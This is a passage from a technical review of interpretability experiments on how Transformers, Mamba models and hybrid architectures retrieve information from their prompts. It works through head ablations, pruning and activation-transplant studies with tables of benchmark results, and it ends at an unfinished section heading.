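To find these heads, Bick and colleagues deleted Llama's layers one after another, starting from the last. Scores on six benchmarks of factual and commonsense knowledge fell, but the MMLU score held up until they reached layer 17. They then took the remaining model, which had about 4 billion parameters, and switched off every head in its last two layers except the gather head, L16H22, and the aggregate head, L17H24. The model still scored 66.3% on MMLU. Without the gather head it scored 24.4%, and without the aggregate head 25.6%, about what guessing would give. The average on the knowledge benchmarks stayed at about 39% throughout these head tests.

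The drop is so steep partly because the experiment had already removed all but one head in each of the last two layers. Removing the remaining head left its layer with no attention.

In the unpruned model the same heads matter less. The test gave the model a made-up dictionary with entries such as "scallops:84" and asked for the value of one key. With 20 entries, Llama-3.1-8B was right 85.6% of the time. Accuracy fell to 76% without the gather head and to 62% without the aggregate head, and the loss from removing the aggregate head grew with the size of the dictionary. Even 62% is far above the roughly 5% expected from picking one of the 20 values at random, so other heads must be able to do much of the retrieval.

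A small detail of the prompt also affects how concentrated retrieval appears. To rank heads, Bick and colleagues used a prompt that ends without a space, which makes the model score unnatural strings such as "is84". With the more natural trailing space, they needed much longer dictionaries before single heads had comparable effects. They suspect that the model spreads retrieval over more heads when the space is present. If that's right, the figures from the unnatural prompt understate how many heads a Transformer relies on in ordinary text.

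The published ranking of the top 50 heads for Llama-3.1-8B includes neither L16H22 nor L17H24, though removing L17H24 reportedly lowers the score on dictionaries of the same size by 24 points. The list may belong to a different model, since it contains no head number above 23 and Llama-3.1-8B has 32 heads per layer. The ablations of L16H22 and L17H24 don't depend on this list.

### The same steps in Mamba, with blurrier patterns

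For state-space models, Bick and colleagues used Falcon-Mamba-7B, which has Mamba-1 layers, and Llamba-8B, which has Mamba-2 layers and was trained to imitate Llama-3.1-8B. A "head" in these models is one of the implied attention matrices, and in Mamba-1 each head is a single channel.

They pruned these models in the same way and kept only the suspected gather and aggregate heads in the last two layers. The table gives MMLU accuracy in percent.

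| Pruned model | Heads kept (gather + aggregate) | Both kinds | Aggregate only | Gather only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 + 1 | 66.3 | 24.4 | 25.6 | 25.6 |
| Llamba-8B | 1 + 2 | 58.9 | 42.2 | 38.0 | 29.8 |
| Falcon-Mamba-7B | 4 + 4 | 52.3 | 35.9 | 39.4 | 25.0 |

All three models do best with both kinds of head. The paper's claim that losing either kind reduces accuracy to near random holds only for Llama. The two state-space models keep roughly 40% to 50% of their margin over guessing when one kind is missing, so their last two layers divide the work less strictly.

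A second experiment restricted which tokens the surviving heads could read. Gather heads could mix tokens only within an option, and aggregate heads could read only the last token of each option. Bick and colleagues report that the masked models were as accurate as their unmodified counterparts. These counterparts must be the pruned models without masks, since by the paper's own figures pruning alone reduces MMLU scores to 98%, 95% and 86% of the full models' scores. The masking result is the best evidence for the mechanism in state-space models because it shows that these particular links between tokens are enough for the task.

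The masks are less strict in Falcon-Mamba than in Llama. Because of Mamba's short convolution, a head that can read only the newline still receives traces of the option's last few tokens.

Falcon-Mamba is the more important of the two cases because it developed the gather and aggregate steps, in layers 35 and 36 of 64, without a teacher model to imitate. Llamba learned to imitate its teacher layer by layer, so it would be expected to inherit the teacher's mechanism, and its gather and aggregate heads are in the same layers as the teacher's, 16 and 17.

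The implied attention patterns in both state-space models are smoother than Llama's. Gather heads pick up tokens from neighbouring options, and aggregate heads attend to the right newline and the tokens around it. Bick and colleagues attribute this to the fixed-size state, which changes gradually and can't shift abruptly between tokens. That would also explain why these models need more aggregate heads, since several imprecise heads can together produce a clearer signal than one.

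### Nine attention heads in Zamba2-7B

Zamba2-7B has about six Mamba-2 layers for every attention layer. Bick and colleagues chose nine attention heads that were especially important for MMLU, seven at layer 47 and two at layer 59. They set the final row of each head's attention matrix to zero, so the last token of the prompt received nothing from that head, while its output to earlier tokens was unaffected. They did not change any Mamba-2 layers.

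MMLU accuracy fell from 64.3% to 34.9%, which cut the margin over guessing to a quarter. The average on the knowledge benchmarks stayed at 70%, so there was no sign of general damage. Together, these results are strong evidence that a hybrid of realistic size depends on its attention heads for the aggregate step. The evidence would be stronger with a control, but the paper reports no comparison with nine other heads from the same two layers.

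Zeroing the final row doesn't test the gather step, because the attention heads can still sum up an option at its newline and the Mamba-2 layers are left intact. The Mamba-2 layers may do the gathering, since options are short and there are many more of these layers than attention layers, but this is an inference. A patching experiment could test it by replacing a Mamba-2 layer's output at the newlines with its output from a run where two options had swapped places, then checking whether the model switches to the other letter.

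The experiment also doesn't show that attention does all the aggregating, since the remaining ten points above chance could come from other attention heads or from the Mamba-2 layers. A later paper, *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* (Bick, Xing and Gu, 2026), did ablate both attention and state-space heads, in a different hybrid converted from a small Llama. It found that 11 of 20 attention heads and 5 of 492 state-space heads were critical for retrieval.

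### What "layer 47" means when layers share weights

It is also harder to say where a head is in Zamba2, because the model reuses its attention blocks. *The Zamba2 Suite* (Glorioso, Anthony et al., 2024) describes a 7B model with only two attention blocks, which the model calls alternately at different depths. Every call to a block uses the same attention weights, but it reads the residual stream at a different depth and keeps its own KV cache. In the original Zamba model, each call also had its own linear map back to the residual stream (*Zamba*, 2024).

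Layers 47 and 59 both use the second block. Head 21 is on the list at both layers, so the nine heads have only eight distinct sets of weights. Training can't tailor a head in this block to layer 47 alone, because the same weights also run at layers 11, 23, 35, 59 and 71. A head can still be useful at one depth and idle at another if only one of the inputs contains something for it to match.

The dictionary test gives conflicting evidence on how much depth matters. In Zamba2-7B, switching off head 28 of the second block gave the same accuracy, 13.9%, at four different layers, and other heads show similar repetition. Bick and colleagues interpret this as a sign that a shared head has the same role at each call. But four calls with different inputs would be unlikely to give identical scores over 1,000 prompts. Their method zeroes a head's output weights, so if the calls share those weights,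 it possibly switched off the head at every call at once.

In the smaller Zamba2-2.7B, the scores do depend on the call. Accuracy was 8.8% when head 0 of the first block was switched off at layer 6, 54.9% at layer 18 and 32.8% at layer 30. The same weights mattered far more at some depths than at others, so in a model like this "retrieval head" has to refer to a head at a particular call.

### Disabling many heads at once

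Bick and colleagues also disabled larger groups of heads in unpruned models, in order of their importance on the dictionary test. Each cell in the table gives the score before and after disabling the heads. SWDE tests how well a model extracts facts from web pages.

| Model | Heads disabled | MMLU | SWDE | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30 | 68.1 → 38.7 | 90.8 → 74.0 | 68.5 → 64.4 |
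| Llamba-8B | 30 | 60.7 → 58.1 | 20.0 → 18.1 | 69.1 → 68.2 |
| Zamba2-2.7B | 20 | 55.7 → 37.2 | 89.5 → 74.4 | 66.8 → 62.6 |
| Zamba2-7B | 30 | 65.1 → 54.0 | 91.7 → 43.7 | 70.6 → 67.3 |
| Zamba2-7B | 60 | 65.1 → 36.2 | 91.7 → 39.6 | 70.6 → 66.5 |

When heads are disabled, the hybrids behave much more like Llama than like Llamba. They lose a large part of their retrieval scores but little of their knowledge scores. On the grade-school maths test GSM8K, Zamba2-7B fell from 60.5% to 7.2% with 60 heads disabled. Zamba2-7B's shared blocks make its head counts hard to compare with Llama's.

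Llamba's slow decline on MMLU fits the idea that it spreads aggregation over many weak heads, but the other results support it less clearly. Its SWDE score started so low that it could not fall much further. On LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, Llamba's perplexity rose by 82%, not far below the 115% rise in Llama-3.1-8B. The smaller Llamba-3B also lost about a fifth of its MMLU score after only ten heads were removed.

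Changing a question's format while keeping its content helps separate retrieval from knowledge. Disabling 20 heads lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score on ARC-Challenge science questions from 54.9% to 47.3% in the usual format, and from 84.3% to 49.3% in a chat format where the model writes out its answer. Both formats require the same knowledge, so most of the extra loss in the chat format probably comes from failing to use what is in the prompt.

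### Putting one attention layer back

Ablation can show that a model uses an attention head, but not whether a recurrent layer could have learned the same function. To investigate this, Bick and colleagues built a state-space copy of Llama-3.1-8B. They trained a Mamba-2 version of each layer separately to match the original layer's output, given the input that layer receives, then stacked the copies without training them together.

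The stack scored 64% on the knowledge benchmarks, close to Llama's 69%, but only 33% on MMLU, compared with Llama's 67%. The researchers then restored one original layer at a time and measured MMLU without any fine-tuning. Most layers made little difference or lowered the score, but layer 17 raised it to 50%. Restoring only the aggregate head L17H24 raised it to 44%, and adding L17H27 brought it to 50%. These two heads therefore account for the layer's whole gain and half of the gap to Llama.

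Layer 16, which contains the gather head, did not produce a comparable gain. Perhaps its Mamba-2 copy already gathered well enough, which would support the supposition about Zamba2. Or better summaries may not help while the next layer can't choose between them.

The 33% baseline understates how well state-space layers can do this. The released Llamba-8B has the same kind of layers and no attention, but its training also adjusted the layers to one another, and it scores 60.7% on MMLU. Recurrent layers can therefore learn most of what the stack was missing. The replacement experiment shows which step is hardest to copy in isolation.

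Based on these results, Bick and colleagues recommend placing a hybrid's attention layers near the middle of the network, where the heads appear in Llama, Llamba and Falcon-Mamba. Zamba2-2.7B doesn't fit this advice well, because its most important head on the dictionary test is at layer 6 of 54. In *The Effect of Layer Ordering in Hybrid Architectures*, Cooper, Ma and colleagues (2026) prove that every order of attention and recurrent layers solves some task with less memory than other orders of the same depth. In small models trained on one such task, the predicted order reached perfect accuracy and the next best stayed below 50%. The paper's attention layers have a limited window, so the result doesn't transfer directly to hybrids with full attention, but it suggests that the best position for attention layers depends on what the model has to retrieve.

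### Do the two architectures retrieve in the same way?

Bick and colleagues argue that Transformers and state-space models develop the same mechanism but differ in how sharply they implement it. Arora and colleagues emphasised the differences, because in their small models attention needed two layers for associative recall and Mamba needed only one. Bick and colleagues reply that small models trained on synthetic tasks can differ from large pretrained ones.

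That is a reasonable point, and Arora and colleagues themselves acknowledge the limits of synthetic tasks. Summaries of whole phrases would do little to help a two-layer model trained only to look up symbols. But Falcon-Mamba and the small Mambas differ in size, depth and training data, so we can't tell from the reply which of these differences produces the second layer.

Arora and colleagues found two stages inside Mamba's single layer as well, which further narrows the disagreement. The first stage usually brought the key and value together at the token after the value. In a dictionary entry such as "scallops:84", that token is the newline, where a gather head would put its summary. For short entries, the two papers could be describing much the same process.

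They make different predictions for long segments. A four-token convolution can't span a twenty-word answer option, so a Mamba model would have to gather it through the recurrent state or over several layers. One could test this by giving Falcon-Mamba the same questions with short and long options and disabling the gather channels in each case. If the convolution gathers short options, disabling those channels should do much less harm with short options than with long ones.

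## Removing attention from Jamba and RecurrentGemma

Switching off nine attention heads in Zamba2-7B removed most of its advantage over guessing on multiple-choice questions. When researchers switched off every attention head in models from two other hybrid families, Jamba and RecurrentGemma, the models failed to retrieve a sentence hidden in their prompt. These experiments don't establish the researchers' conclusion that the recurrent layers play no part in retrieval.

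### Twelve induction heads in a small Jamba

Jamba, from AI21 Labs, repeats a block of eight layers, one with full attention and seven with Mamba. The released model has four of these blocks, so only four of its 32 layers can attend to the whole text. Those four layers have no position encoding. Lieber, Lenz and colleagues (*Jamba*, 2024) found that adding RoPE to a smaller version made little difference, presumably because the Mamba layers already supply word order.

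*Jamba: A Hybrid Transformer-Mamba Language Model* compares a Transformer, a pure Mamba model and a hybrid, each with 1.3 billion parameters and trained on 250 billion tokens, to see what the attention layers contribute. Pure Mamba predicted web text as well as the Transformer but did much worse on three benchmark tasks.

| Model | IMDB | QuAC | NarrativeQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 84.1 | 27.9 | 45.8 |
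| Pure Mamba | 48.8 | 20.2 | 27.7 |
| Hybrid, one attention layer in eight | 90.9 | 26.6 | 43.7 |

QuAC and NarrativeQA test question answering about a text. In IMDB, the model must classify a film review as positive or negative after a few solved examples that each end in "Positive" or "Negative". Pure Mamba often answered "Very Good", "Funny" or "3/10" instead. Such answers can fit the review but still count as wrong, so the score of 48.8 probably reflects how well the model followed the format more than how well it understood the reviews.

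Induction heads are well suited to picking up the format from earlier examples. Lieber and colleagues looked at where the hybrid's heads attended from the final colon of an IMDB prompt, just before the answer. They found 12 heads that attended to the labels of the solved examples, with some in each of the model's three attention layers (4, 12 and 20).

They call this anecdotal evidence, which is fair, because they didn't test the heads on random tokens or report switching any of them off. A head could attend to "Negative" because it is a sentiment word. Each example in the prompt has a colon after both "Passage" and "Sentiment", so a head that matched only the colon would also attend to the first word of every review. The head in their illustration attended to the labels, so it either matched more text than the colon or recognised the labels by their meaning.

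That head is in the first attention layer. If it was matching, a Mamba layer must have written the label it matched, because only Mamba layers move information between tokens below that point. The small Jamba would then have an induction circuit split between the two layer types. Running the model on a repeated sequence of random tokens would be a simple way to check.

### RecurrentGemma has no full attention

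RecurrentGemma, from Google DeepMind, repeats two recurrent layers followed by one sliding-window attention layer. De, Smith and colleagues (2024) introduced this layout in *Griffin*. *RecurrentGemma* (2024) gives the window as 2,048 tokens, in models trained on sequences of 8,192, so no layer can attend to all of a long text.

| Model | Layers | Attention layers | Heads per attention layer | Reach of attention |
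|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jamba-Mini-1.6 | 32 | 4 | 32 | whole text |
| RecurrentGemma-9B | 38 | 12 | 16 | 2,048 tokens |
| RecurrentGemma-2B | 26 | 8 | 10 | 2,048 tokens |

The recurrent layers are also simpler than Jamba's. Their state is a vector. For one entry $s$ of that vector, the update at token $t$ is

$$s_t = \alpha_t\, s_{t-1} + g_t\, x_t \sqrt{1 - \alpha_t^2}$$

Here $x_t$ is the matching entry of the input after a short convolution. The gates $\alpha_t$ and $g_t$ lie between 0 and 1 and depend only on the current input. When $\alpha_t$ is close to 1, the layer keeps nearly all of its previous state and adds little from the new token.

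Each entry of the state changes independently of the others, so the layer has no key for storing a value and no query for looking it up. It can only use an output gate to choose which entries to pass on. The state is also small. The 26 recurrent layers of the 9B model hold about 106,000 numbers in total, roughly 1/300 as many as the 8B recurrent models that Allen-Zhu tested.

Even so, recurrent layers of this type can retrieve a little without attention. De and colleagues trained Hawk, a 7B model with these layers and no attention. It looked up numbers reasonably well in very short phone books but failed on longer ones. Griffin, the hybrid version, looked up numbers perfectly until the phone book was longer than its 1,024-token attention window.

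In another test, a tiny Hawk model learned to recall the token that followed a special marker, and it still did so on sequences several orders of magnitude longer than those in training. This task is easier than general induction because the marker never changes and the layer has only one token to store.

### Keeping only the most focused heads

Zani, Michalak and Abreu (2025), in *Contextual Sparsity as a Tool for Mechanistic Understanding of Retrieval*, switched off all attention in RecurrentGemma-2B. The model failed the needle test completely, but the general quality of its text declined only modestly. Keeping two of the ten heads preserved nearly all of its retrieval ability. Michalak and Abreu (2025), in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, extended the experiment to RecurrentGemma-9B and Jamba-Mini-1.6.

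They ranked heads by the entropy of their attention weights,

$$H = -\sum_j a_{ij} \log_2 a_{ij}$$

which is 0 for a head that puts all its weight on one token and 12 for a head that spreads it evenly over 4,096 tokens. In each attention layer they kept the $k$ heads with the lowest entropy and set the output of the others to zero. Unless they say otherwise, they did this only while the model generated its answer, and left attention intact while it read the prompt.

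The needle was a sentence about eating a sandwich in a San Francisco park. The 100 prompts combined ten lengths, up to 4,096 tokens, with ten positions for the needle. Answers earned partial credit for matching phrases, so the accuracy figures are average scores, not the share of prompts a model got right.

| Model | Heads kept per layer just before the collapse | Accuracy with no heads |
|---|---|---|
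| Jamba-Mini-1.6 | 4 of 32 | about 3% |
| RecurrentGemma-9B | 2 of 16 | 0% |
| RecurrentGemma-2B | 1 of 10 | 0% |

The paper gives 0% for all three models. The 3% figure for Jamba comes from Michalak's bachelor's thesis, *Exploring Retrieval in Hybrid SSM-Transformers*, which describes the same experiments in more detail.

Michalak and Abreu describe retrieval as near-perfect with about 15% of the heads, or 5 of the 32 in each of Jamba's attention layers. That description is generous, since Michalak reports that Jamba's needle score is 16.4% below the intact model's when the other heads are off during both reading and generation.

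The result also doesn't identify a fixed 15% of heads that do the retrieving, because the ranking happens while the model runs and can keep different heads at different moments. Low entropy isn't specific to retrieval, since a head that attends only to the first token has an entropy of zero. Keeping the same number of randomly chosen heads would show whether the ranking matters, but Michalak and Abreu report no such control.

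### Jamba's scores on MMLU and GLUE

If attention only did retrieval, removing it should leave other abilities largely intact. Michalak and Abreu tested this in Jamba with MMLU and with GLUE, a set of nine language-understanding tasks such as judging sentiment. This time they zeroed the heads while the model read the prompt, because both benchmarks are scored by comparing the probabilities of fixed answers, and the model generates no text.

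| Heads kept per layer | Change in MMLU | Change in GLUE |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 32 | about −6 points | −9.1 points |
| None | about −42 points | −6.6 points |

Without attention, Jamba scored close to chance on MMLU. It may still have contained the knowledge but failed to find the right answer letter, as Zamba2 did without its key heads. The drop therefore doesn't show whether attention does anything besides retrieval.

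The small loss on GLUE is better evidence that the model had not broken down. But GLUE is not a very sensitive check, since most of its tasks have only two answers and guessing is right about half the time. Oddly, GLUE scores fell more when five heads per layer were kept than when none were. Michalak and Abreu suspect that their method keeps some of the wrong heads, and that a half-working retrieval mechanism can add noise.

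Their abstract says that the model kept 84% of its MMLU performance with 15% of its heads. That doesn't fit a loss of six points, or the relative loss of only 7.4% that Michalak gives for MMLU. The 84% is probably the needle-in-a-haystack score.

### Does attention do all the retrieving?

Michalak and Abreu interpret their results as "complete functional segregation", meaning that attention does all the retrieval. They checked whether the recurrent layers failed only because the question came last, which Jelassi and colleagues found makes retrieval harder for Mamba. They did this by repeating the text and the question, so that the recurrent layers processed the text a second time with the question already in their state.

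Even with the repetition, retrieval without attention stayed at 0% for both RecurrentGemma models and about 3% for Jamba. Forgetting the needle before reading the question is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

But zeroing attention also disrupts the recurrent layers. In RecurrentGemma-2B, the first attention layer is the third of 26, so zeroing it changes the input to the 23 layers after it. Michalak and Abreu acknowledge that this makes every later activation "imperfect". In the main experiment, the recurrent states were normal at the end of the prompt, but the model then had to use them with inputs unlike those in training, and reading the prompt twice doesn't fix that mismatch.

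A more basic problem with the inference is that the experiment shows that retrieval needs attention, but not that it can do without the recurrent layers. Removing attention would still give 0% if retrieval used a split circuit, with recurrent layers writing labels for attention to match. Ruling out a role for the recurrent layers would require disturbing them and finding that retrieval survives, and Michalak and Abreu never changed a recurrent layer. When 15% of the heads were enough, all of Jamba's Mamba layers were still working.

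A score of zero is still surprising, because the shortest prompts had only 250 tokens and some purely recurrent models find an odd sentence among thousands. Perhaps recurrent layers trained alongside attention are under little pressure to learn retrieval, as Michalak and Abreu suggest. Michalak proposes training a hybrid and a purely recurrent model identically and comparing their recurrent layers, which would address the question much more directly.

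### Editing the attention weights in RecurrentGemma-2B

Another experiment gives some evidence against complete segregation. Michalak and Abreu kept all ten heads per layer in RecurrentGemma-2B and edited the attention weights separately during prompt processing and during answer generation.

| Attention while reading | Attention while generating | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | 50.3% |
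| Unchanged | Only the needle visible | 85.7% |
| Unchanged | Needle hidden | 3.7% |
| Needle hidden | Unchanged | 63.0% |
| Only the needle visible | Unchanged | 70.6% |
| All zero | Unchanged | 68.8% |
| All zero | Only the needle visible | 17.0% |

The intact model scored only about half the possible points, so it is a weak baseline for studying how retrieval works. The attention window can't explain all the misses, because the needle was within the last 2,048 tokens in about 80 of the 100 prompts, judging by prompt lengths and needle positions. Hiding everything except the needle during generation raised accuracy to 85.7%, which suggests that other text often drew attention away from it.

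The most interesting run had all attention set to zero while the model read the prompt, so only the recurrent layers could move information between the prompt's tokens. During generation, the attention heads still found the needle well enough for the model to score 68.8%. If the heads matched previous-token labels, as induction heads do, the recurrent layers must have written those labels.

That would be a direct contribution to retrieval, but I wouldn't lean on this number too heavily.

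When Michalak and Abreu switched off even a few heads per layer in both stages, the same model fell to about 20%. It is unclear why losing a few heads during reading would do more harm than losing all of them.

Michalak and Abreu also noticed that, as generation began, the attention weights on the needle had a large peak at the token the model had to produce next. Wu and colleagues' retrieval score counts this same pattern. Giving all the needle's tokens equal weight during generation cut accuracy to 3.7%, so the peak seems to matter. But Michalak and Abreu didn't score individual heads, so they can't say which heads in RecurrentGemma are retrieval heads.

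### Swapping or blocking information instead of zeroing heads

Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026), in *The Key Handoff*, object that removing a component puts a model into a state it would not otherwise reach, so they swap in activations from a matched prompt instead. Their test problems take two lookups, such as finding who owns a ball and then where that person is.

In RecurrentGemma-9B, one attention layer is mostly responsible for turning the owner into an answer. They replaced the output of the recurrent layer just before it with that recurrent layer's output from a run with a different owner. The lookup for the original owner fell to 70% of its normal strength, and a lookup for the other owner appeared at 39%. Swapping an earlier recurrent layer's output had almost no effect. A recurrent layer can therefore influence what attention looks up, even in one of the models that supposedly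 had complete segregation. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) likewise credits recurrent layers with helping to build attention's query.

Blocking a single route for information also disrupts a model less than zeroing whole layers. In *Balancing Memory Pathways*, Lee, Singh and colleagues (2026) left every layer of Qwen3.5-4B running but stopped either attention or the recurrent state from carrying information from a document to the question about it. Blocking the attention route cut accuracy from 30.2% to 5.1%, while blocking the recurrent route cut it to 20.2%. Attention matters far more by this measure, but the model still lost a third of its accuracy without the recurrent route.

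The recurrent state seems to be of little use by itself for exact retrieval. In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (2026), four models from the Qwen3.5 and Falcon-H1 families got 0 of 600 retrieval questions right when they kept only their recurrent state. In three of the four, that state preserved an assigned persona better than the attention cache did. These results are compatible with the swap in RecurrentGemma-9B, because a recurrent layer can help determine what attention looks up without storing the answer.

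## How linear-attention layers build the query in Qwen3.5 and Granite 4.0

An attention head can find the right item in a prompt only if its query represents what to look for. When a prompt ends with a question, the last token usually isn't the thing asked about, so an earlier layer has to bring that information to the last position. In a full-attention Transformer, only attention can do this. Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) show in *Who Asks, Who Answers* that recurrent layers do it in Qwen3.5 and Granite 4.0. Michalak and Abreu's conclusion that recurrent layers play no part in retrieval therefore doesn't hold for these models.

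The idea that a model works out the request before it fetches the answer comes from studies of full-attention models. In *Look Before You Leap*, Variengien and Winsor (2023) copied the residual stream at the last token of one prompt, partway through the network, into a prompt with a different story and question. The model then answered the first prompt's question about the second prompt's story. This worked in 98 of 106 combinations of model and task, across 18 models with up to 70 billion parameters. In *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) found a few heads whose queries encode a search condition, which they could extract and apply to other lists. Variengien and Winsor suspected that attention carries the request from the question to the last token, but a hybrid has few attention layers to do this and many recurrent ones.

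### Eight pairs and one question

Each prompt in Zeng and colleagues' test contains eight key-value pairs of words, such as "mango=wood", and a question about the value of one key. The researchers also supply the start of the answer, "The value of mango is", followed by two asterisks that open bold type, so the next token has to be the value. Every key and value is a single token. An answer counts as correct only if it has the highest logit in the model's whole vocabulary. To check that the results don't depend on the wording, the researchers use two other formats. One puts the pairs in a bulleted list and rephrases the question, and the other puts each value before its key. Each of the three formats has 100 prompts.

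| Model | Attention layers | Recurrent layers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 6 | 18 (Gated DeltaNet) |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 8 | 24 (Gated DeltaNet) |
| Granite 4.0 1B | 4 | 36 (Mamba-2) |
| Granite 4.0 7B | 4 | 36 (Mamba-2) |

All four models answered at least 99% of the basic prompts correctly. According to Qwen's model card, the attention layer comes last in each group of four, so the 9B model's attention layers are 3, 7, 11 and so on up to 31, counting from 0. Granite has longer runs of recurrent layers. Zeng and colleagues treat each unbroken run as one block.

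One test of where retrieval happens in Qwen3.5-9B cuts the network off after a given layer and passes the residual stream straight to the output layer. The highest-scoring of the eight dictionary values counts as the answer, and accuracy is rescaled so that guessing scores 0 and the full model scores 1. The score stayed at 0 until attention layer 19 was included, then jumped to 0.67. It reached 0.94 with the first 24 of the 32 layers. On six knowledge benchmarks, the score rose gradually with depth and was only 0.47 at 24 layers.

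This method shows when the output layer can decode the answer, which could be after the model finds it. The attention weights are stronger evidence for layer 19, which puts 0.83 of its attention from the last position on the queried entry. Zeng and colleagues call such a layer a reader.

### Removing a block, or transplanting its output

Zeng and colleagues tested each recurrent block in two ways. First, they removed the block by setting the output of its recurrent mechanism to zero at every position, while keeping the feed-forward parts of its layers, which work on one position at a time. Second, they transplanted the block's output between two prompts with the same dictionary but different questions, copying the output at the last position from the run on one prompt (the donor) into the run on the other (the host). If that output determines what the model looks up, the model should answer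 the donor's question in the host run.

| Qwen3.5-9B, basic format | Intact | Layers 0–2 | Layers 16–18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after removal | 1.00 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| Reader's attention to the queried entry after removal | 0.83 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Host answers the donor's question after transplant | – | 0.00 | 0.99 |

Removing layers and transplanting their output give opposite results. Removing layers 0–2 destroys retrieval, but transplanting their output at the last position changes nothing. Removing layers 16–18, just before the reader, doesn't reduce accuracy, but their output determines which question the model answers. The transplant also worked on 97% and 98% of pairs in the other two formats. Transplanting the output of any other block redirected no answers, and neither did transplanting the output of layers 16–18 at the dictionary's positions. Zeng and colleagues call layers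 0–2 the Encode block and layers 16–18 the Address block.

In both Qwen models, the three layers of the Address block work only together. Transplanting any one of them redirected no answers, probably because the other two still carried the host's question. In Granite 4.0 1B, the Address block has nine layers, 16 to 24, and transplanting layer 23 alone redirected the answer in 93% of pairs. Testing one layer at a time would therefore have found this part of the circuit in Granite but missed it in Qwen.

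### The first block mostly translates token identities

Tests show that layers 0–2 make a quite simple contribution to this retrieval task, even though removing layer 0 alone cuts accuracy to 0.05.

Zeng and colleagues changed an entry from "apple=red" to "apple=yellow", then replaced the Encode output at "yellow" with the one "red" had produced in the original prompt. The model then gave the original value in 98% of cases. Swapping keys instead of values worked equally often. Restoring the original input embedding, the vector that represents a token before the first layer, worked every time, so the information was already available before the Encode block.

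They then replaced the whole block with a linear map fitted to its inputs and outputs. The map handles each token separately, so it can't move information between positions, but accuracy on the dictionary task stayed at 1.00. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 10.6 to 44.7, so the original block does more than this for ordinary language. For dictionary lookup, it only has to put each token's identity into a form that later layers can use. This result doesn't fit well with Zeng and colleagues' comparison of the block to a gather head, because gathering combines information from several tokens.

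Other evidence suggests that the first layer matters for nearly everything. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, removed six random layers from Qwen3.5-0.8B in each of five trials. Perplexity rose to 204,370 in the one trial that removed layer 0, and averaged 350 in the other four. A large loss of retrieval after removing layer 0 is therefore poor evidence that the layer has a specific role in retrieval.

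### How the Address block sets the query

The Address block could influence the reader by changing the query at the last position or by changing the keys in the dictionary. Zeng and colleagues separated these by running Qwen3.5-9B with and without layers 16–18 and recomputing the reader's attention with the query from one run and the keys from the other. If $m_e$ is the attention on entry $e$ and $q$ is the queried entry, they measured

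$$\text{selectivity} = \log m_q - \frac{1}{7}\sum_{e \neq q} \log m_e$$

| Query computed | Keys computed | Selectivity | Queried entry ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the block | With the block | 5.45 | – |
| Without the block | With the block | 1.36 | about half of prompts |
| With the block | Without the block | 4.80 | all prompts |

A selectivity of 5.45 means that the queried entry gets about 230 times as much attention as a typical other entry. The ratio drops to about 4 when the query is computed without the Address block, but is still about 120 when the keys are computed without it. The block therefore acts almost entirely through the query.

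The block reads the target from its recurrent state. Zeng and colleagues ran both prompts up to the second-to-last token, copied the states in layers 16–18 from the donor run into the host run, and then processed the host's last token. The model answered the donor's question in 99% of cases. Since the last token and the dictionary are the same in both prompts, the states must differ because of what came after the dictionary. Transplanting the states of the first block or of layers 12–14 had no effect.

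They also tried the reverse, giving the Address block the donor's input at the last position while keeping the host's state, and this redirected no answers. So before layer 16, the last position held no version of the target that could override the state. The target seems to reach the Address block by several routes, because the block's output still redirected retrieval when the researchers left out any one of three upstream blocks in computing it, but not when they left out all three.

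This is much easier for a fixed-size state than storing the dictionary, because choosing among eight entries takes only three bits and the state doesn't need to contain the answer. *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* tested dictionaries of 15 to 30 entries, deleting the recurrent state after the model had read the dictionary but keeping the attention cache. Qwen3.5-4B still answered 89% of questions correctly, the 9B model 94% and the 27B model 99%. The recurrent layers processed the question normally after the deletion, so they could still build a query from it. To answer correctly, the models needed little of whatever the recurrent state had stored about the dictionary.

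### A key or a place in the list

The transplant doesn't show whether the Address block's output specifies a key or a position. The donor and host share one dictionary, so "the entry for mango" and "the fourth entry" lead to the same value. The output could plausibly specify a position, because Enouen and Galhotra found that Qwen3.5 4B and Granite 4.0-H 1B both rely considerably on position when they retrieve items from lists.

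Kale and colleagues separated the two in related hybrids. In a simplified version of their test, the donor prompt says that the ball belongs to Alice, gives Alice's location as the office in its 14th fact, and asks where the ball is. In the host prompt, Alice is in the garden, and the 14th fact puts Bob in the kitchen. The researchers copy the donor's residual stream at the last token into the host, just before the attention layer that does most of the lookup. If the copied state carries the key (Alice), the model should favour "garden". If it carries the position (14th), the model should favour "kitchen", and if it carries the finished answer, "office". The real prompts used letter codes and numbers instead of names and places.

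In Granite-4.0-H-Micro, the transplant raised the answer matching the key by 1.07 logits relative to a neutral alternative, and the answer matching the position by 0.25. In Nemotron-H, the figures were 1.13 and 0.36. The vector therefore carries mostly a key, with some information about position. But when key and position pointed to different answers, the key's answer ranked first among seven candidates only 35% of the time in Granite and 39% in Nemotron-H. Zeng and colleagues' experiment may have succeeded almost perfectly partly because key and position always pointed to the same answer in its prompts.

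Kale and colleagues also show where the key comes from when it isn't named in the question. They trained linear probes to read "Alice" from the residual stream at the last token. In all five hybrids with separate attention and recurrent layers, the probe improved most across an attention layer. This is extremely unlikely to be chance, since these models have few attention layers. For a two-step question, attention probably finds the owner, recurrent layers carry the name forward, and a later attention layer uses it to find the place.

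In Granite, a single recurrent layer, layer 24, carries most of the information about which key to look up. Replacing its output with that from a run with a different key cut the original lookup to 18% of its normal strength, but the lookup for the new key reached only 20%, so the swap was better at blocking the original key than at installing the new one. Layer 24 is also the last layer of the Address block in the 1B Granite model, but the replacement experiment used a different size of Granite.

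### Why the 9B model still answers without its Address block

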